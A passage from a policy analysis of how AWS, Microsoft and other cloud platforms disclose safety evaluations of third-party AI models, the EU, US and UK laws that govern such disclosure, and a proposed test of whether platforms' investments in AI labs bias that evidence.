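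Labs may gain a right to information as well. Article 6(10) entitles business users to free, continuous access to the data that they and their customers generate on the gatekeeper's service. Anthropic could try to use this right to get records of attempts to misuse Claude on Bedrock. But it would need end users' consent to get personal data, and AWS has promised Bedrock customers that it generally does not share their prompts with labs, so it is unclear how much Anthropic would receive. The insurer could use the article to get data from its own chatbot, but not to learn about attacks on other companies' chatbots.

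### Whether a model catalogue is a "ranking"

Article 6(5) prohibits a gatekeeper from ranking its own products above similar ones from other companies and requires it to rank all of them on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions. Microsoft's safety leaderboard is a ranking in the ordinary sense of the word, and a recital mentions ratings as a form of prominence.

Article 2(22) of the DMA defines ranking more narrowly, as the prominence of goods or services on online intermediation services, social networks, video-sharing platforms or virtual assistants, or the relevance that search engines give to results. Cloud computing is not on that list, although the DMA covers it elsewhere.

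The DMA's ranking rule probably doesn't reach the Foundry or Bedrock catalogue. The DMA takes its definition of an online intermediation service from a 2019 regulation, under which businesses must be offering goods or services to consumers, meaning individuals acting outside their trade or profession. Foundry and Bedrock sell mainly to companies and developers. Article 6 also applies only to the services named in a designation decision, and the Commission designated AWS and Azure as cloud computing services.

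If it did, the next difficulty would be deciding which models are the gatekeeper's own. The DMA treats companies as one undertaking when one controls the other, and defines control as the possibility of exercising decisive influence. Nova clearly belongs to Amazon. Claude would count as Amazon's only if Amazon could exercise decisive influence over Anthropic, and Amazon's shares in Anthropic reportedly carry no voting rights.

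Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is a closer case. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. Material influence is a lower standard than the EU's test of decisive influence, so Microsoft probably wouldn't meet that test either. Its contract with OpenAI has since become less restrictive.

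The requirement for non-discriminatory conditions protects every product in the ranking, whoever owns it, so a minority stake would matter less under this requirement. If it applied to Foundry, Microsoft could not use its stake in OpenAI as a reason to rank a GPT model above Grok. The definition of ranking is therefore a bigger gap than the treatment of minority stakes. Extending that definition to cloud catalogues would cover favouritism towards the platform's own models and towards labs in which it has invested.

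The fair access rule, Article 6(12), is similarly limited. It requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions of access only to designated app stores, search engines and social networks. The DMA defines an app store as a kind of online intermediation service, so the problem about consumers applies here too. A lab waiting months for a listing, as xAI did with Grok 4, probably couldn't use the article to speed it up. It could still bring a case under ordinary EU competition law, but it would have to prove that the platform dominates a market and abused that position.

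### What the AI Act makes labs document

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to prepare documentation for businesses that build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII sets the minimum contents:

- the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date and licence;
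- its architecture and number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets);
- the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs;
- the tools and instructions needed to integrate it;
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the lab selected it.

The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Labs have until August 2027 to document models they released before the duty began. Open-source models are exempt unless they are capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

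An insurer that launches a chatbot in the EU under its own name is the provider of an AI system. It can therefore ask the lab that built the model for its documentation, even if the insurer bought the model from a platform. For Grok 4.2, it could ask xAI about the architecture, which Microsoft's catalogue page marks as not supplied, though xAI could still withhold trade secrets.

Annex XII doesn't mention safety test results. Labs must record how they evaluated their most capable models, including any adversarial testing, but they prepare that record for the EU's AI Office. Businesses building on the model have no right to see it. An insurer among them could argue that a known weakness to jailbreaks is a limitation it needs to understand, and the lab could answer that a general warning is enough. The text supports the insurer's argument but doesn't specify how much detail the lab must give.

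The transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice adds that labs that signed it should normally answer a business's request for further information within 14 days. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025, but xAI signed only the safety chapter. xAI must still meet the Act's documentation duty and show in some other way that it does.

### Provider, distributor or neither

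Under the AI Act, Amazon is the provider of Nova, because it developed the model and sells it under its own name, but not of Claude, which Anthropic developed and Amazon sells as Anthropic's. Similarly, under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a lab that uploads its model to a repository hosted by another company remains the provider. Unlike a repository, a platform may also run the model and bill for it, but neither activity makes it the developer.

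A platform that hosts another lab's unchanged model is probably neither its provider nor its distributor under the Act, though this is an inference. The Act defines a distributor as a company that makes an AI *system* available, and a platform selling plain access to Claude supplies a *model*. A system is what a business builds on top of the model, such as the insurer's chatbot. The Act's specific duties for distributors also apply only to systems it classes as high-risk.

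A platform's legal status changes when it does more than host a model. Microsoft becomes the provider of an AI system when it builds a GPT model into its Copilot assistant, and OpenAI then owes Microsoft the same documentation it owes the insurer. Under the guidelines, a company that retrains a model using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original becomes the provider of the modified model. Microsoft uses the same fraction in its governance framework. Adding a safety prompt, as Microsoft did to Grok 4.1, involves no retraining and so doesn't cross that threshold, even though it can change which requests the model refuses.

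A platform that only hosts a model therefore has no clear right under Article 53 to the lab's documentation and no duty to pass it on. The insurer has to get the documentation from the lab, with which it may have had no previous contact.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires safety disclosures from frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report on their website covering the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

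The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer that breaks the rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. California has enforced these rules since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act has very similar ones.

Neither state requires a company that merely hosts a model to publish the report, link to it or check that it exists. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have duties only for models they develop themselves, and only if those models are large enough. The required risk summaries also leave out much of what worries the insurer, such as a chatbot that insults customers or reveals their medical history, because such failures fall far short of a catastrophe.

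### Misleading claims and biased rankings

A platform that publishes little can still break the law if what it publishes is misleading. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices, so the FTC can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC also expects companies to have evidence for factual claims about their products.

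Two cases show how the rules against deceptive claims could apply to model marketplaces. In 2020 the comparison site LendEDU paid $350,000 to settle FTC charges that it had promised objective rankings of financial products while selling the higher positions. A platform that advertised an objective safety ranking while moving its partners' models up the list would risk the same charge. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In independent testing, the tool was 53% accurate on general text. By the same reasoning, AWS should have evidence for its claim that Grok 4.3 has a "low hallucination rate".

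Omissions are harder to challenge because Section 5 of the FTC Act contains no general duty to publish safety results or investments. The FTC would have to show that leaving them out made the rest of the page misleading. Microsoft's GPT-5.1 page is a plausible example because it gives jailbreak scores for two older models under the heading "Safety evaluations". Microsoft could reply that the page names those models beside their scores.

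A 2024 FTC rule also prohibits a company from presenting a review site as independent if the company controls the site and the site covers the company's own products. The rule probably doesn't affect Microsoft's leaderboard, because Microsoft runs it under its own name.

EU law protects business customers through a 2006 directive on misleading and comparative advertising. A company that compares its product with a competitor's must do so objectively, using features that are relevant, representative and verifiable. If Google advertised Gemini as safer than GPT-6 Astra based on a private test, OpenAI could object that nobody can verify the comparison. A court would first have to decide that the claim was advertising, which is less certain if it appears on a technical leaderboard than in a sales brochure.

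### Liability after someone is hurt

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim compensation for injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data without proving negligence. The insurer could not claim for its own business losses.

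The man whose chatbot told him that his head injury didn't need a doctor could sue the insurer as the maker of the chatbot, and perhaps the lab as the maker of a defective component. They might argue that bad information harmed him, and that the directive does not count information as a product. He would answer that the defect was in the software that produced the information.

It is less clear whether the platform is liable. A distributor is liable only if the injured person cannot identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one within a month. But a company that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer. Microsoft listed the provider of GPT-5.6 Sol as "Azure OpenAI", the name of its own service, so a claimant could argue that Microsoft presented itself as the model's maker. The directive also treats some digital services as components, so a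 claimant might argue that running the model makes the platform liable too. These are inferences that no court has tested.

Under the directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. A court could therefore order Microsoft to disclose its unpublished red-team reports on a model, but only after somebody had been hurt.

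### Government purchasing and the Amazon product case

US government purchasing rules come closer to requiring a platform to hand over a lab's documents. In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to obtain certain items when they buy large language models, including an acceptable use policy, a model card, system card or similar document, user guidance, and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

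A platform that sells a lab's model to an agency would have to get these documents from the lab. The policy implements a presidential order on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, so the documents need not cover weapons or jailbreaks in any depth. The policy also gives private customers no rights. Still, a platform that has collected a system card for a federal agency could show it to the insurer with almost no extra effort.

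A different precedent comes from product safety law and involves Amazon's retail business. In July 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission ruled that Amazon was a distributor of goods that other companies sold through its "Fulfilled by Amazon" service. The case involved more than 400,000 products, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound an alarm and hairdryers without protection against electric shock. In January 2025 the agency ordered Amazon to notify buyers and offer refunds. Amazon sued in March 2025 to overturn the order, arguing that it had only provided logistics.

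The law exempts companies that *solely* receive, store or transport goods. The agency decided that Amazon did much more, because it also dealt with customers, handled returns and had some control over prices. A platform that runs a lab's model, bills for it and answers support calls also does more than store and deliver it. But the law covers consumer products, and access to a frontier model sold to an insurer almost certainly isn't one, so the case is useful only as an analogy.

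Product safety law is still a good analogy. In the US, it requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately when they learn of a dangerous defect, so a shop that discovers a faulty heater cannot wait for the factory to report it. The state laws on AI incidents, by contrast, require only the developer to report.

### Britain relies on voluntary steps

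The UK has also found that Amazon and Microsoft hold significant market power in cloud services, but its response has been milder. In July 2025, the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the authority consider giving both companies "strategic market status", the UK counterpart of gatekeeper designation. The CMA's board decided against this in March 2026, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions around*, and Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* describes the cloud investigations as apparently on hold.

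The board instead welcomed changes that the companies had offered to make. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition* (2026) lists the main ones. Both companies will drop their fees for moving data out when a UK customer switches provider, lower them for customers who use several clouds, and build direct connections between their data centres. The CMA cannot itself enforce these commitments, according to ICLE. The board planned to review progress after six months. On 15 October Amazon updated its own account, *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* (2026), to include services it had added during the year.

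None of these changes concerns safety information, although cheaper switching would help a customer who discovers a flaw and wants to leave.

The CMA is taking a firmer line on Microsoft's business software, including Windows, Word and Copilot. It found that Microsoft charges AWS and Google much more for some of this software than it charges its own Azure customers. In its *Proposed decision* (2026) of 16 October, the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for the business software. It published the responses on 2 December and will decide in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). The CMA may do further work on cloud licensing and AI features, so a designation would probably affect Copilot sooner than Foundry's catalogue.

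If the CMA designated a company for its cloud service under the UK's 2024 digital markets law, it would have better powers to enforce neutrality than the DMA provides. It could require the company to give users clear and accurate information about the service. It could also stop the company from favouring its own products, and would not have to fit a model catalogue into the EU's definition of ranking to do so.

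### The duties side by side

The last column covers a platform that hosts another lab's model unchanged. "Inferred" marks conclusions based on the law's text rather than on a ruling about model marketplaces.

| Source | Who is bound | Information covered | Effect on the hosting platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMA, Article 6(2) | Amazon and Microsoft, from June 2027 | Non-public data from business users and their customers | Cannot use it to compete with them; probably protects many labs (inferred) |
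| DMA, Article 6(10) | Amazon and Microsoft, from June 2027 | Data that business users and their customers generate | May have to give labs some usage data (inferred) |
| DMA, Articles 6(5) and 6(12) | Gatekeepers, for certain services | Ranking conditions; terms of access | Probably none (inferred) |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | The model's provider | Capabilities, limitations and technical details; no explicit duty to share test results with customers | Probably none (inferred) |
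| California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Uses and restrictions; large developers' catastrophic-risk assessments | None |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Most US businesses | Misleading statements and omissions | Applies to the platform's own claims |
| EU advertising directive | Advertisers | Misleading claims; comparisons with competitors | Applies to advertising; unclear for leaderboards (inferred) |
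| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers and, in some cases, distributors | Evidence a court orders after someone is harmed | Possible liability, especially under its own brand (inferred) |
| US federal purchasing policy | Agencies, and sellers through their contracts | Use policy, model or system card, user guidance | Must supply these if the contract requires them |
| US product safety law | Manufacturers, distributors and retailers | Dangerous defects in consumer products | Probably none for hosted models (inferred) |
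| UK digital markets law | Companies with strategic market status | Whatever information the CMA requires about the service | None yet for AWS or Azure |

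## Whether financial interests change the safety evidence customers see

Almost none of these laws require a platform to tell customers what it knows about a model's weaknesses. Platforms therefore have plenty of room to protect their investments by staying quiet, and a motive to do so. Finding out whether any of them does this requires testable predictions.

| If money affects the evidence, a platform will | Innocent explanation | What would tell them apart |
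|---|---|---|
| Say less about the weaknesses of labs it owns more of | Those labs' models are safer, or the contract leaves testing to the lab | A model with a known weakness, from a lab the platform partly owns |
| Test rivals' models more harshly | The rivals' models really are less safe | A wider gap between labs in the platform's tests than in independent ones |
| Say too little about every model it sells | Staff are behind with the paperwork | Pages that still lack results the platform has had for months |

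A platform could do all of these at once, and some would hide others. For example, if it says almost nothing about any model, its pages will look even-handed.

### What Microsoft's pages show

Microsoft is the easiest platform to test because it has published unfavorable findings about models it sells and its stakes in the labs differ widely. It owns its MAI models outright and held roughly 27% of OpenAI in October 2025. The $5 billion it pledged to Anthropic would have bought less than 3% of the company at its September 2025 valuation. Microsoft has no known stake in xAI, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI.

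In addition to the pages compared earlier, the table includes Microsoft's catalogue pages for *DeepSeek-V3.1* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, *Kimi K2.6*, *gpt-5.5*, *gpt-5.6-luna*, *MAI Image 2* and *grok-4-20-reasoning*. It covers only each model's main page.

| Models | Microsoft's stake in the lab | What the page tells customers about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, 4.1 Fast, 4.20 and 4.3 | None known | Less safe or less aligned than other models Microsoft sells directly |
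| Grok 4.6 | None known | Uses to avoid; no findings |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | None known | Less aligned than other models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash 0731 | None known | Nothing |
| Kimi K2.6, from Moonshot AI | None known | Higher risk of reproducing protected material |
| GPT-5.1 | Roughly 27% | OpenAI's scores for two older models |
| GPT-5.5 | Roughly 27% | Nothing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | Roughly 27% | Mentions safeguards; no findings |
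| Claude Opus 4.7 | Small | Refers to Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Opus 5 | Small | Nothing |
| MAI Image 2 | Microsoft's own model | General risks of image models; no evaluation results |

All of the broad warnings are about labs in which Microsoft has no known stake, and none is about OpenAI. A biased platform would produce this pattern. The warnings also cost Microsoft little, since a customer who is put off Grok can buy a GPT model from the same catalogue. Under the earlier incentive model, Microsoft may even profit from the switch.

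But the five warnings cover only two labs, so they are much weaker evidence than five independent warnings would be. The Grok warnings use similar wording from one version to the next, and the versions probably share many of the same weaknesses. The warnings are therefore closer to two observations, one for xAI and one for DeepSeek, and two labs could easily have less safe models for reasons unrelated to Microsoft.

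Newer models do not fit the pattern either. Microsoft lists DeepSeek V4 Pro as generally available, but the model's page has no safety section. Grok 4.6 also had no warning in August. A company trying to steer customers away from rivals would have had good reason to keep issuing warnings. The notice about Kimi K2.6 is also hard to reconcile with a campaign against rivals, because Microsoft warned only about protected material and recommended the filter designed for it, without calling the model unsafe in general.

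Microsoft called Grok 4.1 Fast "less safe" on its catalogue page but was less blunt in its announcement, where it wrote that the model "may demonstrate increased risks in safety testing". Any seller might soften bad news in an announcement, whether or not it owned shares in a competitor.

### Contracts and late paperwork

The type of contract explains why Microsoft publishes no evaluation of Claude, but not why it publishes none of GPT-5.5, which it sells directly. For directly sold models, Microsoft promises customers documentation of the risks, mitigations and limitations. On the GPT-5.5 page, Microsoft describes the model's abilities and suggests uses for it, but the section on uses to avoid contains only the stock line that the provider has not supplied the information. Microsoft recommends GPT-5.6 Luna for customer support, among other uses, and mentions "built-in safeguards" but gives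 no test results, so the insurer looking for a chatbot would not learn how often those safeguards fail.

Late or careless paperwork probably accounts for some of this. The page for GPT-5.1 carried scores for older models, and the Grok 4.2 page that was online in June reported a finding about Grok 4.1. An undated Microsoft page, apparently later, gives the finding for Grok 4.20 itself, so Microsoft seems to have corrected the record. The clearest sign of carelessness is on the page for Microsoft's own model, MAI Image 2, where Microsoft states under "Safety evaluations" that the provider has not supplied the information.

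Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card*, for another of the company's own models, refers readers to a technical paper that covers safety evaluations in detail. This is more helpful than a blank section, but customers have to open a second document to find out how the model did.

Paperwork is a weaker excuse for not publishing safety results once a model is generally available, as DeepSeek V4 Pro is. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a redesigned internal standard whose requirements apply "consistently across the models, platforms, and applications we develop and deploy". Microsoft may well follow that standard when it reviews models, but it could test every model by the same rules and still publish the results for only some of them, and customers see only the published results.

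Microsoft's recent pages best fit the prediction that a platform says too little about every model it sells. The pages don't show why, because the same gaps could come from a busy team that hasn't finished its template or from a sales department that dislikes warnings.

### Do independent tests agree about Grok?

Testers with no cloud business found problems with Grok at least as large as those Microsoft reported, which suggests that Microsoft did not exaggerate them. In Stanford's HELM Safety results, Grok 4 did far worse than GPT-5.

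*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full report on FAR.AI's tests, counts a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one dangerous subject, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. A random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Timm and colleagues also tested some older models, which allows a closer check on Microsoft's warning. They found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 but none for GPT-5.5. Microsoft had called Grok 4.3 less safe than other models it sells directly, a group that includes GPT-5.5. The tests covered help with weapons and cyberattacks, however, so the results support Microsoft's warning about jailbreaks but not its separate warning about hateful, sexual and violent content.

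Their results make the missing warning for Grok 4.6 harder to explain. The jailbreaks for biological weapons that they had found in Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse in every other subject. xAI may have fixed the problem between versions 4.5 and 4.6. If it did, Microsoft could have published that as good news for customers.

The warning about DeepSeek has similar support. Microsoft wrote that external researchers had also found V3.1 less aligned than other models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested a later DeepSeek model, V3.2-Speciale, which had an attack success rate of 11.67% on plain harmful requests and 45.33% under jailbreak attacks. The Claude models had rates near zero in both conditions. The test shows that weak safeguards were not unique to V3.1, but it can't confirm Microsoft's result for that model because it covered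 a different version.

Independent tests can confirm that Grok is less safe than GPT, but checking whether Microsoft measured the difference fairly requires comparing the gap they find with the gap Microsoft reports. On HELM's version of HarmBench, GPT-5 beat Grok 4 by 58 percentage points. If Microsoft's own test put the gap at 75 points, other explanations for the extra 17 points, such as different graders or settings, would have to be ruled out before anyone blamed Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. A 55-point gap would need no such explanation. Microsoft's pages for Grok 4.20 and 4.3 refer customers to benchmark charts, so an outsider could start making this comparison without confidential data.

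The most revealing case would be a model that did poorly in these tests and came from a lab the platform owns. OpenAI's recent models don't qualify because they did well, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro does. If Google's catalogue page warned customers about Gemini as bluntly as Microsoft warned them about Grok 4.3, that would be strong evidence against bias. The lack of a warning would be weaker evidence of bias, because many pages on other platforms don't have one either.

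### Does leaving Claude unevaluated help Anthropic?

When a platform doesn't evaluate a model, the lab that made it benefits if the model is unsafe but loses the chance of a good result if it is safe. Anthropic appears to be in the second position, since Claude did very well in both sets of independent tests and C# Corner's second-hand figure from Microsoft's benchmarks was also low. A full evaluation would probably have given Anthropic a good result to show cautious buyers. Without one, an insurer whose purchasing rules require a review by the platform would have to choose GPT or even Grok.

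The arrangement benefits Anthropic in some ways. Microsoft hasn't evaluated Claude, so it can't issue an adverse finding about it or use one to require safeguards of customers, as it does with Grok. Microsoft (2025) also praised Claude as trustworthy and built for safety when it arrived on Foundry, without an evaluation to support the praise. Overall, the arrangement probably harms Anthropic slightly, though Anthropic's detailed system cards make up for part of the loss.

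Harm to Anthropic would suit Microsoft if it earned more from OpenAI's sales than from Anthropic's, as its much larger stake suggests. But Microsoft's stakes don't predict which labs it evaluates:

| | Microsoft evaluates the models | Microsoft does not evaluate the models |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft has invested in the lab** | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| **No known investment** | xAI, DeepSeek | Many developers of open models on Hugging Face |

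Microsoft evaluates the models it sells directly and, according to its transparency note, no others, so the contract for a model fully predicts whether Microsoft evaluates it. Showing favouritism would require evidence that Microsoft's interest in OpenAI affected the contract with Anthropic, for instance by leading Microsoft to refuse Anthropic the terms it gave xAI. Nothing public suggests that this happened, and Anthropic may have wanted this contract, since it has been moving towards running Claude itself on every platform.

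### Evidence from other markets

Economists and medical researchers have measured similar conflicts of interest for decades. Their results show how large the resulting bias can be and how to detect it, though they can't show what Microsoft or Amazon does.

**Credit ratings.** Rating agencies assess how likely a company is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, almost 800 in all, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings on average. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or issuers with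 weaker credit, where S&P had more reason to be generous.

The main objection is that the higher ratings may have been more accurate. A company that pays an agency may also give it more information, and S&P could have learned that it had been too strict. The pattern across bonds makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The study is relevant to model marketplaces because it compares two intermediaries' judgements of the same product. But the incentives differ because companies paid S&P for the rating itself, whereas a platform earns money when the model sells.

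For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay recruited shoppers to install a browser extension that recorded what Amazon showed them. Amazon's own brands appeared higher in search results than products that were similar on measures such as price and customer ratings. The advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one sellers get by paying for a sponsored position.

Amazon may know things about the products that the researchers could not observe. If shoppers return Amazon's batteries less often than a rival's, a fair ranking would put Amazon's higher. The result applies most directly to Nova on Bedrock, where Amazon also ranks its own products beside other companies'. It applies less to Claude, because Amazon owns only part of Anthropic. The result also concerns how products are placed rather than whether their faults are disclosed.

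Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers for the Cochrane Collaboration, which compiles medical evidence. Studies sponsored by drug and device companies were 27% more likely than other studies to report that a treatment worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. This may be because companies pay for trials of products they already expect to succeed, rather than because sponsorship biases the results.

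*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this objection by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives but had different sponsors. A drug appeared about 50% more effective when its manufacturer paid for the trial. Much of the difference seemed to come from unpublished unfavourable trials, and it shrank as researchers had to register trials in advance. Psychiatric drugs may be unusually open to this bias because their trials rely heavily on ratings of patients' symptoms.

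A lab that tests its own model and writes the system card is in much the same position as the drug manufacturer. A platform with a minority stake has a less direct interest, so we should not expect a 50% effect on catalogue pages. Oostrom's result is more useful as a warning about omitted evidence. Published trials could all be accurate and still mislead doctors overall, and a catalogue with no false statements could mislead the insurer in the same way.

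### Comparing the same labs on two platforms

Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared different agencies' ratings of the same bond, and Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs with different sponsors. A researcher could likewise compare the safety evidence that different platforms show customers for the same AI model, because labs sell their models through several platforms that own different shares of those labs.

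Microsoft owns a much larger share of OpenAI than Amazon does, and neither has a known stake in xAI. If owning part of a lab makes a platform protective of it, Microsoft should say less about OpenAI's weaknesses, relative to xAI's, than Amazon does.

The researcher first lists the known safety facts about each model, using only sources outside the platforms. One entry might be that a lab's system card reports a 12% failure rate on a jailbreak test. The list has to be final before anyone looks at the catalogue pages, or the researcher may unconsciously choose facts that one platform happens to omit. Two people then read the pages, with the companies' names blacked out as far as possible, and record which facts each page discloses. Suppose they get these invented results:

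| | Lab A (xAI) | Lab B (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 (Microsoft) | 60% | 40% |
| Platform 2 (Amazon) | 50% | 45% |

The test statistic is:

(A1 − B1) − (A2 − B2) = (60 − 40) − (50 − 45) = 15 percentage points

Microsoft discloses 20 points more about xAI than about OpenAI, while Amazon's difference is only 5 points. Microsoft's difference is therefore 15 points larger, which fits the idea that platforms protect the labs they own, since Microsoft has a larger stake in OpenAI. If Microsoft owned xAI instead, the same 15 points would be evidence against that idea.

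To see what the subtraction removes, think of each share as the sum of three parts: how easy the lab makes it to report its weaknesses, how much the platform usually writes about safety, and any special treatment, *f*, that the platform gives that lab. The first two parts cancel, which leaves:

(fA1 − fB1) − (fA2 − fB2)

If Microsoft wrote longer pages and disclosed 10 percentage points more about each lab, its shares would be 70% and 50%, and the result would still be 15. The result also stays the same if xAI publishes clearer documents than OpenAI, provided this helps both platforms equally.

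Special treatment can have causes other than money. One platform may have updated its page more recently than the other, or may run a model with an extra filter that makes an old weakness irrelevant. Differences between contracts are the biggest problem. If the researcher used Anthropic instead of xAI, Microsoft's practice of not evaluating Claude would affect the result even if its investments had no influence. Comparing only models sold under similar contracts would help, but if a platform's financial interests shaped the contract, doing so would also remove part of the bias the researcher is looking for.

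The test also misses any bias that the platforms share. Suppose Microsoft and Amazon both want to protect OpenAI, and each leaves out another 10 points' worth of facts about it:

(60 − 30) − (50 − 35) = 15 percentage points

A comparison of the two companies could show no difference even if customers of both now know less about safety, because both companies own shares in OpenAI. Credit ratings had the same problem. A comparison of the two agencies after 1974 would have found no difference because issuers were by then paying both.

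The test also misses safety information that platforms omit for every model. The main pages for Grok 4.6 and a recent GPT model gave no safety test results on either Foundry or Bedrock. If the researcher counted only test results, all four shares would be zero, and the difference between them would also be zero, which would look like perfect fairness. The researcher should publish the four shares as well as the difference, and list the most serious facts that every platform left out.

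A convincing result would take a lot of pages. With 20 facts in each of the four groups, and treating the facts as independent, the standard error is:

√((0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 20) ≈ 0.22

That is 22 percentage points, so a difference of 15 could easily be chance. Each group would need about 174 facts for 15 points to be two standard errors from zero, or roughly nine models per lab with 20 facts each. The number needed would actually be higher, because a platform that leaves one test result off a page will often leave off the others.

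None of the studies of AI models or marketplaces discussed so far has made this comparison, and possibly nobody has. The closest evidence is that Microsoft warns about Grok 4.3 while AWS praises it. That covers only one lab, and Microsoft may simply be franker than Amazon in general. Adding both catalogues' descriptions of an OpenAI model, such as GPT-5.5, would complete the comparison.

A researcher could also compare a platform's pages before and after its stake in a lab changes. Amazon, for instance, may have to buy more OpenAI shares if the lab goes public. If Amazon's pages became less informative about OpenAI after the purchase, but not about xAI, long-standing differences between the labs would not easily explain the timing. The listing itself might have made OpenAI's lawyers more cautious, but then Microsoft's pages should change too. Many of the pages have no revision history, so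 someone would have to start saving copies now, before the purchase.

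## Proposed neutrality duties and the objections to them

Nobody has shown that a platform hid a model's weaknesses to protect an investment, but lawmakers could reduce the risk without waiting for proof. Several writers have proposed neutrality rules for AI companies. These rules deal mainly with prices and access, so a duty covering safety information would have to borrow from them and add new provisions.

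### Neutrality rules for labs and clouds

In mid-2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a startup whose software writes code, five days' notice that it would lose access to Claude models. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's chief scientist said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had a competing product, Claude Code.

In *AI Neutrality*, a proposal for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) call on Congress to ban AI labs from "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similar customers in price, speed, reliability or access to model versions. Their sample bill takes this wording from the US Communications Act of 1934. It would also ban specific practices, such as reserving scarce computing power for companies the lab has invested in, charging customers for switching models, and using an app's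 private business data to compete with it. Labs would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service. They could still charge more for faster service if they treated everyone who bought it alike (Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, *Net Neutrality for AI*).

Ramzanali and Rajan intend the bill to include an exception for fraud and security risks, but the clause literally says that a lab *need not* protect against malicious activity, when it should say that a lab *may*. Congress would have to fix the wording, because a lab must be able to cut off a customer who is using its model to hack hospitals.

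Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, make the same argument for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. They point out that US lawmakers required railroads, and later telegraph and telephone companies, to serve customers without discrimination.

None of this would help the insurer from the earlier examples find out how often Claude complies with harmful requests. The bill applies to anyone who "offers" a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model that others build on, so a court might apply it to Amazon for selling Claude on Bedrock. But Amazon could comply by charging every Bedrock customer the same prices and giving none of them safety information.

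Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, proposes rules for the platforms themselves. A cloud company could not discriminate between similar users in access, price or quality of service, even if it owned part of one of them. It could not offer discounts for promised spending, and this ban would remove one reason for a platform to welcome sales of a rival's model. It could not use private information about customers' cloud use for business decisions, except to run or improve the cloud. The FTC, the Justice Department, state attorneys general and injured companies could all sue, and injured companies could claim three times their losses. The platform would have to publish its prices and service policies, but not its safety tests.

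### Using platforms as inspectors

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving cloud companies a role in AI regulation similar to that of banks, which must check their customers for signs of money laundering. Cloud companies would help secure AI systems, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, check that labs follow the rules, and cut off those that don't. The proposal covers companies that rent out computing power, but not services such as Bedrock and Foundry that sell access to ready-made models.

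Its warning about conflicts of interest still applies to those services. When a cloud company and a lab are the same firm or close partners, Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from fast progress. They recommend extra outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and possibly limits on the partnerships.

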